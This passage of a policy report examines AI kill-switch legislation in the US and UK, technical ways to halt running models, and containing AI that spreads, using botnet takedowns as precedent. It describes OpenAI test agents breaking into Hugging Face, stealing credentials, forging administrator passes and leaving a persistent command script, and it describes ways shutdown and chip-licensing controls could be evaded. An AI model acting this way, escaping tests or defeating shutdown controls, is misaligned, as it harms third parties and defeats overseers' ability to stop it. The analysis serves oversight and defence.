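None of these counts during "red-teaming", which means testing a system by attacking it, or during "other structured testing".

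Only the second trigger requires any harm, and the fourth is very broad. An email assistant that obeys an instruction hidden in an advertisement is pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, so a single hijacked assistant could count as a loss of control. Federal guidance, by contrast, excludes such attacks, known as prompt injections, from its definition of a control incident. The main safeguard against overreaction is that an order must be proportionate to the incident.

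The bill is too narrow in another way, because a model's dangerous abilities alone would not trigger its powers. Lieu's office presents it as an answer to both the July attack and the awkward use of export law in June. But the Commerce Department acted in June because of what Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were able to do. Unless one of those models had also done something on the bill's list, the secretary would have had no incident to act on, and the government would still have needed export law.

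An order could require the company to stop the model from producing answers, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, or shut the model down altogether. CISA would write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to do all of this. When writing them, it would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, giving it less computing power, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

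A company that received an order would have to save the model's weights and activity records, tell operators and users how the order affected them, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check by audit or inspection. Saving the weights allows investigators to study the model and the company to restart it if the order was a mistake, but it also means that somebody has to guard the dangerous model.

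The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would then have five days to reply, and no reply would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force during this time, so if the company asked on the second day, its system could be offline for a week before it had an answer. The company could also appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no end date for an order.

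A company that disobeyed could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. For a company that barely met the revenue threshold, each day's fine would equal about two weeks' revenue. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in $20 million in three and a half hours, and might prefer to pay while its lawyers argued. The attorney general could then ask a court to enforce the order, and disobeying the court would be much riskier for the company than paying the fine.

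### Would it have covered the July attack?

The bill's text is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the drafters almost certainly did not have the attack in mind. Most of the agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never sold, and all of them were being tested at the time. OpenAI's lawyers could base an argument on each of these facts.

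| Wording in the bill | Reading that includes the attack | Reading that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| The company "makes such technology available to a third party" | OpenAI sells other large models, which is enough to bring the company and all its large models under the bill | The bill applies to OpenAI only for models that it sells, and it never sold the prototype |
| The incident happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" | Hugging Face's servers were not part of any test | The agents did everything in the course of a test |

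OpenAI should lose the first dispute. The definition of a covered company includes the condition about third parties, but the definition of a covered model has no similar condition. Reading "such technology" to mean one particular model would also have an absurd result. That model would need $500 million of revenue from the previous calendar year, so no newly released model could qualify in its first year. The government would still have to show that developing the prototype took $100 million of computing power.

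It is harder to say whether the testing exclusion applies. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. It doesn't define "other structured testing", but a court could decide that this must be controlled too. Nobody controlled the agents once they were on Hugging Face's servers. That wasn't safe, and the exclusion presumably exists to let developers provoke bad behaviour safely.

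On the other hand, a fixed set of scored tasks such as ExploitGym is a highly structured form of testing. The bill excludes conduct that occurs during testing and does not require that the conduct stay inside the sandbox. Courts are also reluctant to interpret a law beyond its wording when it carries heavy penalties. The exclusion would apply equally to the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though OpenAI sells that model, because they were taking the same test.

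The testing exclusion matters well beyond this case because many of the known incidents happened during tests, including the intrusion into the Australian health portal and the Claude models' break-ins at three companies. Moran's other bill, on incident reporting, has a narrower exemption, which covers behaviour that a test was designed to bring out. Congress could copy that wording and add that no exemption applies once a model reaches a computer belonging to someone outside the test.

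Even if the bill had applied, a shutdown order would have come too late to help Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not find the connection until 20 July. An order might have helped with the clean-up, when OpenAI overlooked a running copy of the prototype for several days. If OpenAI had been required to certify a complete shutdown to the government, it would have had a strong reason to search more thoroughly the first time.

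### Blocking a model before it does harm

The AI Kill Switch Act works only after something has gone wrong. Two other American proposals would let the government step in earlier, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an analysis by the AI news publication Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government demand limits on how fast capabilities grow.

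Lieu's bill would let a model run until an official finds a reason to stop it, while Schiff's would keep it from the public until an official agrees to the release, so delays would hurt the developer. Schiff's bill would have given the government a proper legal route in June, but it would do less about a prototype that nobody planned to release. The SAFE AI Act fits the July incident better because evaluators inside the company could see such a prototype. However, it is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

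Two proposals would give these powers to a new regulator in the Commerce Department, while Lieu's would give them to Homeland Security. If Congress passed more than one, it would need to decide which agency's instructions took priority. None was law as of 4 December.

### The British amendments

In Britain, backbenchers tried to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Labour MP Alex Sobel made the first attempt, in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or the AI systems in it. Eleven other MPs from several parties supported it, as did the campaign group ControlAI, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

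The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risks included large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, and severe, large-scale harm to human life. This is a much higher bar than the American bill sets. A model hiding its actions from its developer would not be enough to meet it.

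The regulations would also have required data centres to install any equipment they needed in order to comply, set up secure channels to the minister, hold regular drills, and fix the cause of an emergency before restarting. Within seven days of using the power, the minister would have had to report to Parliament and try to arrange a debate in each House.

MPs discussed the amendment on 16 June but did not vote on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records three votes that day. Two were on other new clauses, and the third was on an amendment about fair trials, according to Beyond the Vote's *Division No. 26* (2026).

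Lord Clement-Jones took the idea to the House of Lords, with support from Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. His version, in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), extended the duties to companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale and added prison sentences of up to two years. He also proposed letting the AI Security Institute set standards for some frontier systems and suspend those that did not meet them.

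The drafting was flawed. Both versions made it an offence to fail to prepare for a shutdown order, but neither expressly made it a crime to ignore one. Clement-Jones's added paragraph on prison sentences also changed the numbering, so the passage about a company's right to go to the High Court referred to the wrong powers. Government lawyers could have fixed these problems quickly if ministers had wanted the power.

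### Why the government refused

The British government has rejected a call for an AI "kill switch", according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). On 11 September a government spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", that blocking models at home would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, and that companies were responsible for making their products safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a switch in one country would do little to protect it from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

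A British minister could not stop AI development worldwide, but the amendments were about British data centres and systems in use in Britain. Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, gave the examples of criminals running cyberattacks from a British data centre and somebody building a superintelligent system on British soil. A domestic power could help in both cases, whatever happened abroad.

A week before the rejection, ministers were exploring powers to limit access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). Officials told LBC that they were still considering "targeted interventions". But the government refused to back a separate bill from Sobel that would ban the development of superintelligent AI, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

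### The power that ministers wrote for themselves

The government had meanwhile tabled an amendment of its own that could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. It would let a minister order providers of essential services to stop using, disable or remove a product that posed a risk to national security, wherever in the world its supplier was. Ministers used a similar power over phone companies, given to them by the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, to order the removal of Huawei equipment from 5G networks.

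Under these "vendor-related directions", a minister could tell a power company to disconnect an American AI model without ordering the developer to do anything. The developer could keep running the model for everyone else.

The bill already contained a wider power to give directions on national security grounds. In one respect this power is easier to abuse than the one the government rejected, because a minister could leave out the reasons for a direction and forbid the company to reveal that it existed. In February a minister assured MPs that somebody in Parliament could scrutinise even redacted directions. Parallel Parliament (2026), which republishes parliamentary debates, records an MP's complaint that a later letter was vaguer. Parliament would receive copies by default, with "alternative options" where national security made that impossible. Sobel and Clement-Jones would have required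 a report within seven days every time.

The bill returned to the Commons on 24 November with the clause on AI agents that the Lords had added. That clause would let the government investigate an incident but not switch the agent off. The bill was not yet law in early December.

### Political and mistaken shutdowns

A government could use a shutdown order to punish a company that had criticised it or to help a competitor. Lieu's bill would require an incident, consultation with two other senior officials and a report to Congress. But the officials all serve the president, and the triggers are so broad that a hostile administration could probably find an incident at any large developer. An honest mistake could also be expensive for the company, which would be offline while it appealed.

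Supporters can reply that the present situation is worse. In June the government needed no incident to restrict Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had little hope of help from a court. A law with clear triggers and a right of appeal would be an improvement, but only if officials used it instead of the existing export law, which Lieu's bill leaves unchanged. A time limit would help more. Congress could make an order lapse after two weeks unless a judge extended it, much as Britain's emergency regulations lapse without Parliament's approval.

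### Services that depend on the model

If hospitals and banks rely on a model, switching it off could hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the analytics company ThoughtSpot, argues that a large organisation may run thousands of connected models and agents, and that stopping them all to deal with one could do more damage than the incident. It recommends knowing which passwords and systems each agent can reach, and cutting off only those.

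That advice suits a company better than a government. An official in Washington can't know which password to cancel, and needs a power to use when the company can't or won't act. The American bill does allow partial measures, such as suspending one pattern of use. Moving customers to an earlier version would also reduce the disruption, provided that version doesn't have the same fault.

The British amendments were much less targeted. They would have let a minister close a whole data centre, which might also host the records of a hospital that had never used the AI system. Neither version required the minister to weigh the harm to the data centre's other users first.

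### A switch that hackers could use

A shutdown system is a target for hackers, since anyone who took it over could turn off a service that millions of people use. An MP raised a version of this problem in June, recalling that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China.

The risk of hacking depends on who operates the switch. Under Lieu's bill, the government would send an order and the company's staff would carry it out, so an attacker would have to break into the company or forge a convincing order. Under the British amendments, officials could also have turned systems off themselves when a company broke the rules. A permanent remote connection for that purpose would have given hackers another way in. Ministers don't need such a connection if they can telephone someone who can check that the order is real, which is a good reason for the drills that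 Sobel proposed.

This leaves some risk, because the company still needs internal controls that can stop a model quickly, and an intruder might find them. But a developer needs such controls for its own emergencies anyway.

### Models run from abroad

Most of the models Britain depends on are American, which limits what a British shutdown order could do. The order could apply to customers and data centres in Britain, but the developer could keep the model running elsewhere, and an agent on a foreign server could still attack British systems.

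Britain's dependence on American AI also exposes it to shutdowns it did not choose. Onwurah mentioned the withdrawal of Fable 5 because it showed that Washington could already switch off a service that British organisations were using. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the argument that British firms therefore need to rely less on foreign technology. A British shutdown power would not reduce that reliance, since the country would still need an alternative when the Americans withdrew a model.

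Ministers fear that regulation would make the dependence worse. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that forcing developers to accept independent testing could cost Britain its access to frontier models, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He said that having "no one to regulate" was as bad as having no regulation. His argument has some force against compulsory testing, which developers would face with every model. It is weaker against an emergency power, because a company that never expects to cause a catastrophe has little reason to leave the British market over such a power.

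## How is a running AI system actually shut down?

Staff at the company running an AI system usually have to carry out the shutdown, whoever orders it. A large AI service has no single off switch because its developer loads the same weights onto many groups of chips, often in several data centres. A traffic program sends each question to whichever copy is free. If one copy fails, the program uses another, and the system may start a replacement automatically. Engineers design services this way to keep them running through a fire or a power cut. Unplugging one server, or even one building, may therefore only move the work elsewhere. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) adds that data centres have backup systems to save work during an outage.

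### Seven places to stop a system

The times in this table are rough, and assume that somebody with the right access is awake.

| What responders stop | Who controls it | How fast | What else breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session | User or operator | Seconds | The task in progress |
| An agent's credentials | Operator, or the service they open | Minutes | Any other program using the same credentials |
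| A user account | Developer or cloud provider | Minutes | Everything that customer does with the model |
| One model version | Developer, and any cloud provider that hosts it | Minutes to hours | Every product built on that version |
| The stored weights | Developer | Hours to days | Research and restarts; running copies continue |
| The chips | Data centre's owner or tenant | Minutes, if responders know which chips | Other programs on the same machines |
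| The data centre | Its owner | Minutes to hours | Every customer in the building |

A government does not directly control any of these points unless it owns the system. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that even under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government would rely on private companies to cooperate.

Ending a session stops one conversation or task and leaves every other agent running. Cancelling an agent's credentials, such as passwords, is often more useful, because without them it can still write plans but can't log in anywhere. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that does both, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. An operator can use it to halt a request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Some credentials are hard to cancel, though.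 On 9 July, OpenAI's agents obtained access passes to its package service that were valid for a year.

Stopping one version of a model affects far more people. Anthropic received the US government's export control order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By late that evening, it had disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, while its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available (Fortune, 2026). The order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not separate them from other users, so the narrowest shutdown it could carry out cut off everyone's access to the two models.

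Locking away the stored weights stops people from starting new copies of the model, but it doesn't stop a copy that is already running, because the chips hold the weights in memory. After the July attack, OpenAI moved the saved versions of its prototype to restricted storage, removed the copies that researchers had been using and began changing the encryption keys.

Switching off the chips stops a running copy at once. But scheduling software may treat this as a fault and restart the job on other machines, so responders should cancel the job first.

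Closing a data centre is the bluntest option. Cutting the mains supply from outside may only start the backup generators, so the owner's staff would normally have to shut down the equipment. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, reserves shutting down power and other critical infrastructure for the most severe emergencies, because losing power could kill people on life support. These methods also depend on the system still being in data centres. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as fairly straightforward in that case and much harder once copies are running on personal computers.

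### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders saw that agents were scanning the company's network and let the test continue. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI made stopping such tests the default. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes the new procedure.

At OpenAI, small detectors check the model's internal activity at every word fragment. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

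Under this rule, uncertainty leads to a pause. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the first alert would have stopped the agents about two hours before they read OpenAI's stored passwords and keys. The rule may not have stopped the test on 27 June, because a scan of the internal network might not have counted as a critical breach. As of its August report, OpenAI was still deciding which behaviour should trigger which response.

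An agent can do a lot in half an hour. On 11 July, a Hugging Face server's credentials appeared on the agents' message board just 26 minutes after the server first exposed its secrets. OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting a problem, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses anything.

The company therefore wants to rely less on people. It is working on a way to end tests automatically if the staff it pages don't answer, and its longer-term goal, according to Axios, is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Gruetzemacher compares automatic stops to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange. Automatic stops suit accidents, where stopping the process ends the problem. For a system that actively resists, Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of increasingly strong measures, with people authorising each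 one.

If OpenAI is right that its new monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, the security team would have heard by early on 10 July, nine days before the alert that led to the shutdown. Even a much smaller improvement would have left time to prevent the break-in.

The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their answers. In August, OpenAI required it for training and tests with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of its more powerful Astra model with tools.

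### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

A decision to pause is useful only if responders can find every copy, and in July one copy of the prototype went unnoticed for days. To address this, OpenAI has installed Control Room, a system it announced in November, across its research computers. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains how it works.

Each research job gets an identification number linked to an approved safety case. Before a model answers a request, the software running it checks with Control Room that the job may continue. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system marks its number as stopped, and the software refuses the next request. This takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions to avoid checking too often.

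Responders no longer have to search for copies, because each copy has to request permission. An unregistered copy could still evade the system, so the system's usefulness depends on OpenAI connecting every copy to it. The job's ordinary code also keeps running after the model stops responding.

If Control Room itself fails, the models stop. This is sensible for research, where a false alarm wastes time and money. It could be dangerous in a hospital, where a fault in the safety system would shut off a tool doctors were using.

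### Chips that need a licence

These controls all depend on the developer, and most are software that an intruder might alter. In 2025 OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, called for kill switches in the hardware itself, according to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*. Some researchers want to go further and build chips that run only with an outside authority's permission.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design for a chip that needs repeated licences to keep running. The chip generates a random number and sends it to an authority, which uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number and returns it. The chip checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and the chip stops working when none is left. The owner can't reuse an old licence, because the chip generates a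 new number each time.

The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is hidden and disconnected from the internet. Petrie would place thousands of separate copies of the licence-checking circuit on each chip, so that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Ten thousand copies of 40,000 transistors each would use only about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's H100.

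No such off-switch is ready for use, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classes it as still needing research and development. The H100 already has some useful parts, including built-in keys, a check that its internal software is genuine, and counters that record how much work it has done. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. On that schedule, licensing would become effective between late 2031 and 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would remain outside the scheme for a long time. An earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), aimed for a version within a year, ideally as a software update to chips already sold. Petrie considers that approach faster but easier to defeat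 by physical tampering.

Congress is closer to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass. Nvidia already offers customers a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can identify which country their chips are in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, quotes a clause specifying that the act does not require a kill switch. Representative Bill Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify their licence before connecting.

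Petrie also considers how people might attack a licensing scheme. Somebody with expensive equipment could try to edit a chip's circuits or disrupt its power at the moment it checks a licence. The thousands of separate circuits make this hard to repeat across many chips. Stealing the signing key would be much more effective, since the thief could issue unlimited licences. Destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. Keeping more copies protects against destruction but makes theft easier, so Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the key.

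Whoever holds the key could also abuse it. According to *Resourced Authority* (2026), real authority over the chips lies with the key. A government that controlled it could cut off a rival country's companies, or its own critics, by refusing to renew their licences. Ansari expects many states to reject a scheme that gives anyone such leverage. Sharing control among countries would help, but how much depends heavily on the voting rule. If every country had to approve each licence, any one of them could shut down everybody's chips. If one approval were enough, a single country could keep a dangerous system running. A majority rule avoids both problems, though it would still let a bloc of allies cut off everyone else.

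Licensing would also be slow in an emergency. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't disable every chip. The authority would then have to wait days for a dangerous system's licences to run out, and everything else on those chips would stop too. This makes licensing better suited to stolen or smuggled chips than to an agent that has just broken into a network.

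### A hospital triage service

Suppose ten hospitals share a service that uses an AI model to read the notes on each arriving patient and sort patients by urgency. Together they receive 120 patients an hour. If the model stops, the hospitals can spare eight nurses, who can each sort ten patients an hour. One evening, the government tells the developer to act against the model.

| Response | Who sorts the patients | Unsorted after three hours |
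|---|---|---|
| Throttle the model to half speed | Model 60 an hour, nurses 60 | 0 |
| Switch to an earlier version | Earlier version, 120 an hour | 0 |
| Shut down, with no plan | Nurses, 80 an hour | 120 |
| Shut down, and four more nurses arrive after an hour | Nurses, 80 an hour, then 120 | 40 |

Throttling limits how many requests the model handles. It helps if the model is overloading another system, or if staff need time to check its answers. If the model has started to rank heart attacks as minor complaints, halving its requests only halves the number of mistakes.

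Falling back to an earlier version looks best in the table, but only if that version is ready and doesn't have the same fault. It may rate urgency differently, so the hospitals need to test it on past cases, and their software has to accept its answers. The developer must still offer it and have enough computing power for all the other customers who switch on the same evening. All of this has to be done before the order arrives. Anthropic's customers had at most a few hours' warning in June, which is far too little time for a clinical test.

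A full shutdown is the safest choice if nobody trusts any version of the model. But without a plan, 120 people are waiting to be triaged after three hours, and one of them may be having a stroke. Four extra nurses can stop the queue from growing but can't shorten it. A fifth would clear a queue of 40 in another four hours. The hospitals need an on-call list, paper forms and staff who have practised with them.

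TechTarget advises technology managers to consider such interventions in their supplier contracts. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, a security executive says smaller organisations may find this hardest because they are more likely to depend on a single frontier model.

People who could order a shutdown may hesitate if there is no fallback. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) therefore proposes that no deployment should create dependencies that prevent a safe shutdown. If a deployment already has such dependencies, the system should stop safety-relevant work until its operators can safely switch it off again. For the hospitals, that could mean going back to nurses during quiet hours until there is a workable plan for busy hours.

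### Keeping the weights and the logs

Deleting a dangerous model destroys evidence that investigators need. They need the weights to test whether the fault came from a hidden trigger, whether other versions share it, and what the model might do next time. They also need the logs, because the weights don't record which systems the model entered or what it changed.

Responders should therefore copy the evidence before they wipe anything. An agent's recent notes and temporary passwords may exist only in a computer's memory, which is erased when the power goes off. If waiting is safe, it is better to disconnect the machine from the network, copy its memory and then turn it off.

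If OpenAI's responders had emptied the agents' outside storage account as soon as they found it, they would have destroyed the files that led them to Hugging Face.

Preserved evidence is dangerous if other agents can reach it, so responders need to keep it in isolated storage and cancel any working passwords it contains.

### What outlasts the shutdown

Agents in an earlier run had left a stolen signing key and code for forging administrator passes in a part of OpenAI's package service that needed no login. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found them and made themselves administrators. They could forge a new pass whenever they liked, so they didn't need to leave a program running. Neither stopping the first model nor deleting the accounts it had created could have prevented this, so OpenAI had to replace the key.

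Programs that an agent has installed elsewhere can also keep running after the agent is shut down. At Hugging Face, the agents left a script that checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds. If OpenAI had stopped every model that week, the script would have kept checking, and anyone able to edit the dataset could have sent it commands.

Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* notes that stopping an agent doesn't cancel a payment instruction it has already sent or restore a customer record it has changed. The hospitals would have the same problem. If the model had been ranking patients wrongly for three hours before the order, it would have sorted 360 people, and some might already have gone home. Staff would need the logs to find and reassess them.

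Gruetzemacher advises removing the threat completely before relaxing any containment, because any part that remains can restart the incident. Before the hospitals reconnect a model, they should replace every credential the old one could reach, remove any programs it installed and correct the patients' records. Otherwise, even a sound replacement would use records that contain the old model's mistakes.

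## What could a government do about an AI system that has spread beyond its developer's reach?

OpenAI was able to end the July attack because all the agents ran on its own computers. If copies of the prototype had been running elsewhere, a government would have had to find them and persuade or force the computers' owners to stop them. No government is known to have done this with an AI system, but police have long dealt with malicious software that spreads across other people's computers.

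### How a model gets out

It is hard to judge from public evidence how often thieves steal model weights. Older models have leaked, but there is no well-documented theft of a current frontier model. This is only mildly reassuring, since thefts by spy agencies rarely become public. When senior American officials accused Chinese companies of "stealing" in July, they meant distillation, not the theft of weights, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

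Developers also publish weights on purpose, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K3. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Moonshot considers Kimi K3 weaker overall than the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but better than Claude Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch. In June the US government had tried to keep Fable 5 from foreigners because it thought the model was dangerous. Kimi K3 may be less dangerous, since a model that is good at rebuilding software isn't necessarily good at hacking, but a downloadable model has come close to one that officials tried to restrict. In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban published weights, arguing in part that defenders need capable models too.

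A system might also spread by itself. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which models did this. However, none of the agents in the summer's incidents is known to have copied its own weights to an outside computer.

### Cutting off the attacker

A botnet is a network of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely, usually without their owners' knowledge. The computers need a channel for receiving commands, and police usually attack that channel first.

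In March 2026, American investigators used seizure warrants to take over web domains and servers behind four botnets, while authorities in Canada and Germany acted against the suspected operators. The botnets had infected more than three million devices, many of them routers and web cameras, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities Disrupt World's Largest IoT DDoS Botnets Responsible for Record-Breaking Attacks* (2026). Krebs on Security's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026) adds that one of the four, Kimwolf, used a new method to reach devices inside home networks. Kimwolf's spread slowed after a security company published the flaw it used, but rival botnets began to spread by the same method, competing for the same devices.

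Some attackers keep several channels for sending instructions to infected machines, in case they lose one. The Glassworm botnet, which targeted software developers, had four. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes how the security company and its partners cut all four simultaneously on 26 May. If they had left one open, the operators could have used it to send new instructions.

### Deleting PlugX by court order

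Seizing a server leaves the malicious software on the victims' computers. To remove it, police have to change files that belong to people who have done nothing wrong.

The FBI has removed PlugX, a program that lets hackers steal files, from infected computers. The FBI says the Chinese government pays the group that uses it. This version of PlugX spread through USB devices and contacted a single server, whose address was written into its code. French police gained access to that server. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, so investigators could send that command to an infected computer the next time it contacted the server.

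The FBI needed a warrant for the computers in the United States. The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application* relies on Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which lets a single judge approve remote searches across the country if somebody has illegally damaged computers in five or more federal court districts. The crime was knowingly sending a program to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation.

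Each warrant lasted 14 days and did not allow the FBI to read or copy anyone's files. The FBI tested the command beforehand to check that it did not affect legitimate files. It also got permission to delay telling the owners, because publicity might have prompted the hackers to change the software. It planned to notify the owners later through their internet providers.

The Justice Department says nine such warrants allowed the FBI to delete PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks between August 2024 and 3 January 2025. At least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but one computer can use many addresses over a year, so the two figures can't be compared directly. In December, after almost four months of work, the FBI told the court that numerous computers were still infected, even though the software was not trying to evade removal.

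### Sality, a botnet with no central server

Sality had infected computers since 2003 and had no central server to seize. Each infected machine kept a list of others and exchanged messages with them directly. Every 40 minutes it checked whether those machines were online, and it eventually dropped any that didn't answer. It accepted any publicly reachable machine that replied in the right format, without checking who ran it.

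On 31 August 2026, investigators used this weakness against the botnet. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that the company's computers joined the network, made infected machines drop their real contacts, and took those contacts' places on the machines' lists. Redirecting traffic to a harmless destination in this way is called sinkholing. CrowdStrike could not contact the many infected machines behind firewalls, so it had to wait for them to check in.

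The operation against Sality covered more than 15,000 infected machines. The Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that American agencies seized domains linked to the malware, while Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others in Europe. The criminal can no longer send anything new to the machines, but malicious software already on them stays active until somebody removes it. The Shadowserver Foundation, a security non-profit, is helping to notify the victims.

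Police can also combine these methods. In November, investigators, with court approval, removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers and seized the American domains that criminals used to control it, according to the Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018.

### What would be different with AI

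Cutting off an AI agent's communications may not stop it from working on whatever goal it already had, because it can plan its own next step. A machine in a botnet, by contrast, mostly waits for new commands. Seizing a message board like the one OpenAI's agents used in July would stop copies from sharing stolen passwords, but they could still use the ones they already had.

The technical methods used against malware may not work on an AI system either. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which a file of weights lacks. Sality's weaknesses lasted for two decades because its operator had no practical way to update the software on infected machines. But a capable AI system could rewrite the program its copies use to communicate as soon as the first attempt to disrupt it failed.

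The PlugX warrants would be a good precedent if a criminal ran stolen weights on hacked computers. They fit less well if the criminal pays for the computers, because then nobody has damaged them. Police would instead need an ordinary warrant for the cloud provider, or the provider could close the account for breaking its terms. If a system had spread without anybody intending it, prosecutors might struggle to show a judge that anyone had committed the crime the rule requires. Congress could fix this by adding a ground for a warrant that doesn't depend on finding a culprit.

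Hardware, however, favours the defenders. A cheap router can run a botnet program, but a large AI model needs a lot of fast memory. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them just to hold its weights. Rounding each weight to 4 bits cuts this to four chips, still far more than most homes or offices have. Three million hacked routers and cameras could therefore form a formidable botnet but would be very poorly suited to running a frontier model.

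### Searching the data centres

Most chips suitable for running such a system are in data centres, so a government looking for unauthorised copies would probably start with the companies that own these chips or rent them out. A cloud provider knows who is paying for each group of chips, how heavily the chips are used and how much data they send. It can look for customers who used stolen payment cards, new accounts that rented many chips on the day of a theft, or machines that are busy when their owner thinks they are idle.

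If the provider can read the stored files, it can also compare them with a digital fingerprint of the missing weights. An exact fingerprint no longer matches if anyone changes or rounds the weights, so investigators would also need to compare samples of the weights, or ask the suspect model questions and compare its answers with the original's. Confidential computing would make these checks harder because it would hide any user's work from the chip's owner, whether that user is a developer or a thief.

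Only the developer and its partners should have the weights of a closed model, so a matching file found anywhere else is suspicious. But thousands of people may be running a published model such as Kimi K3 for good reasons, and the file alone can't show which copy is attacking a bank. Investigators would have to trace the attack to the computer behind it, as they do with ordinary hackers. The government could ask websites to stop offering a dangerous model and cloud companies to stop running it, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies. The American debate about Kimi K3 in July was about sanctions on its developer and controls on chips, neither of which would remove existing copies.

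Some chips also escape governments' notice. White House official Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had trained Kimi on Nvidia chips that were either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. If he is right, neither Nvidia nor the US government stopped a very large project while it was under way, and a few chips running one copy of a model would be much harder to notice.

A shortage of chips hinders training a model more than running a finished one. Transformer reports that DeepSeek's chief executive told investors he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. At 13 chips per copy, 16,000 could run more than 1,200 copies of a one-terabyte model. Searching the large providers could still limit how far a system spreads, even if the search misses some copies.

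### Copying against removal

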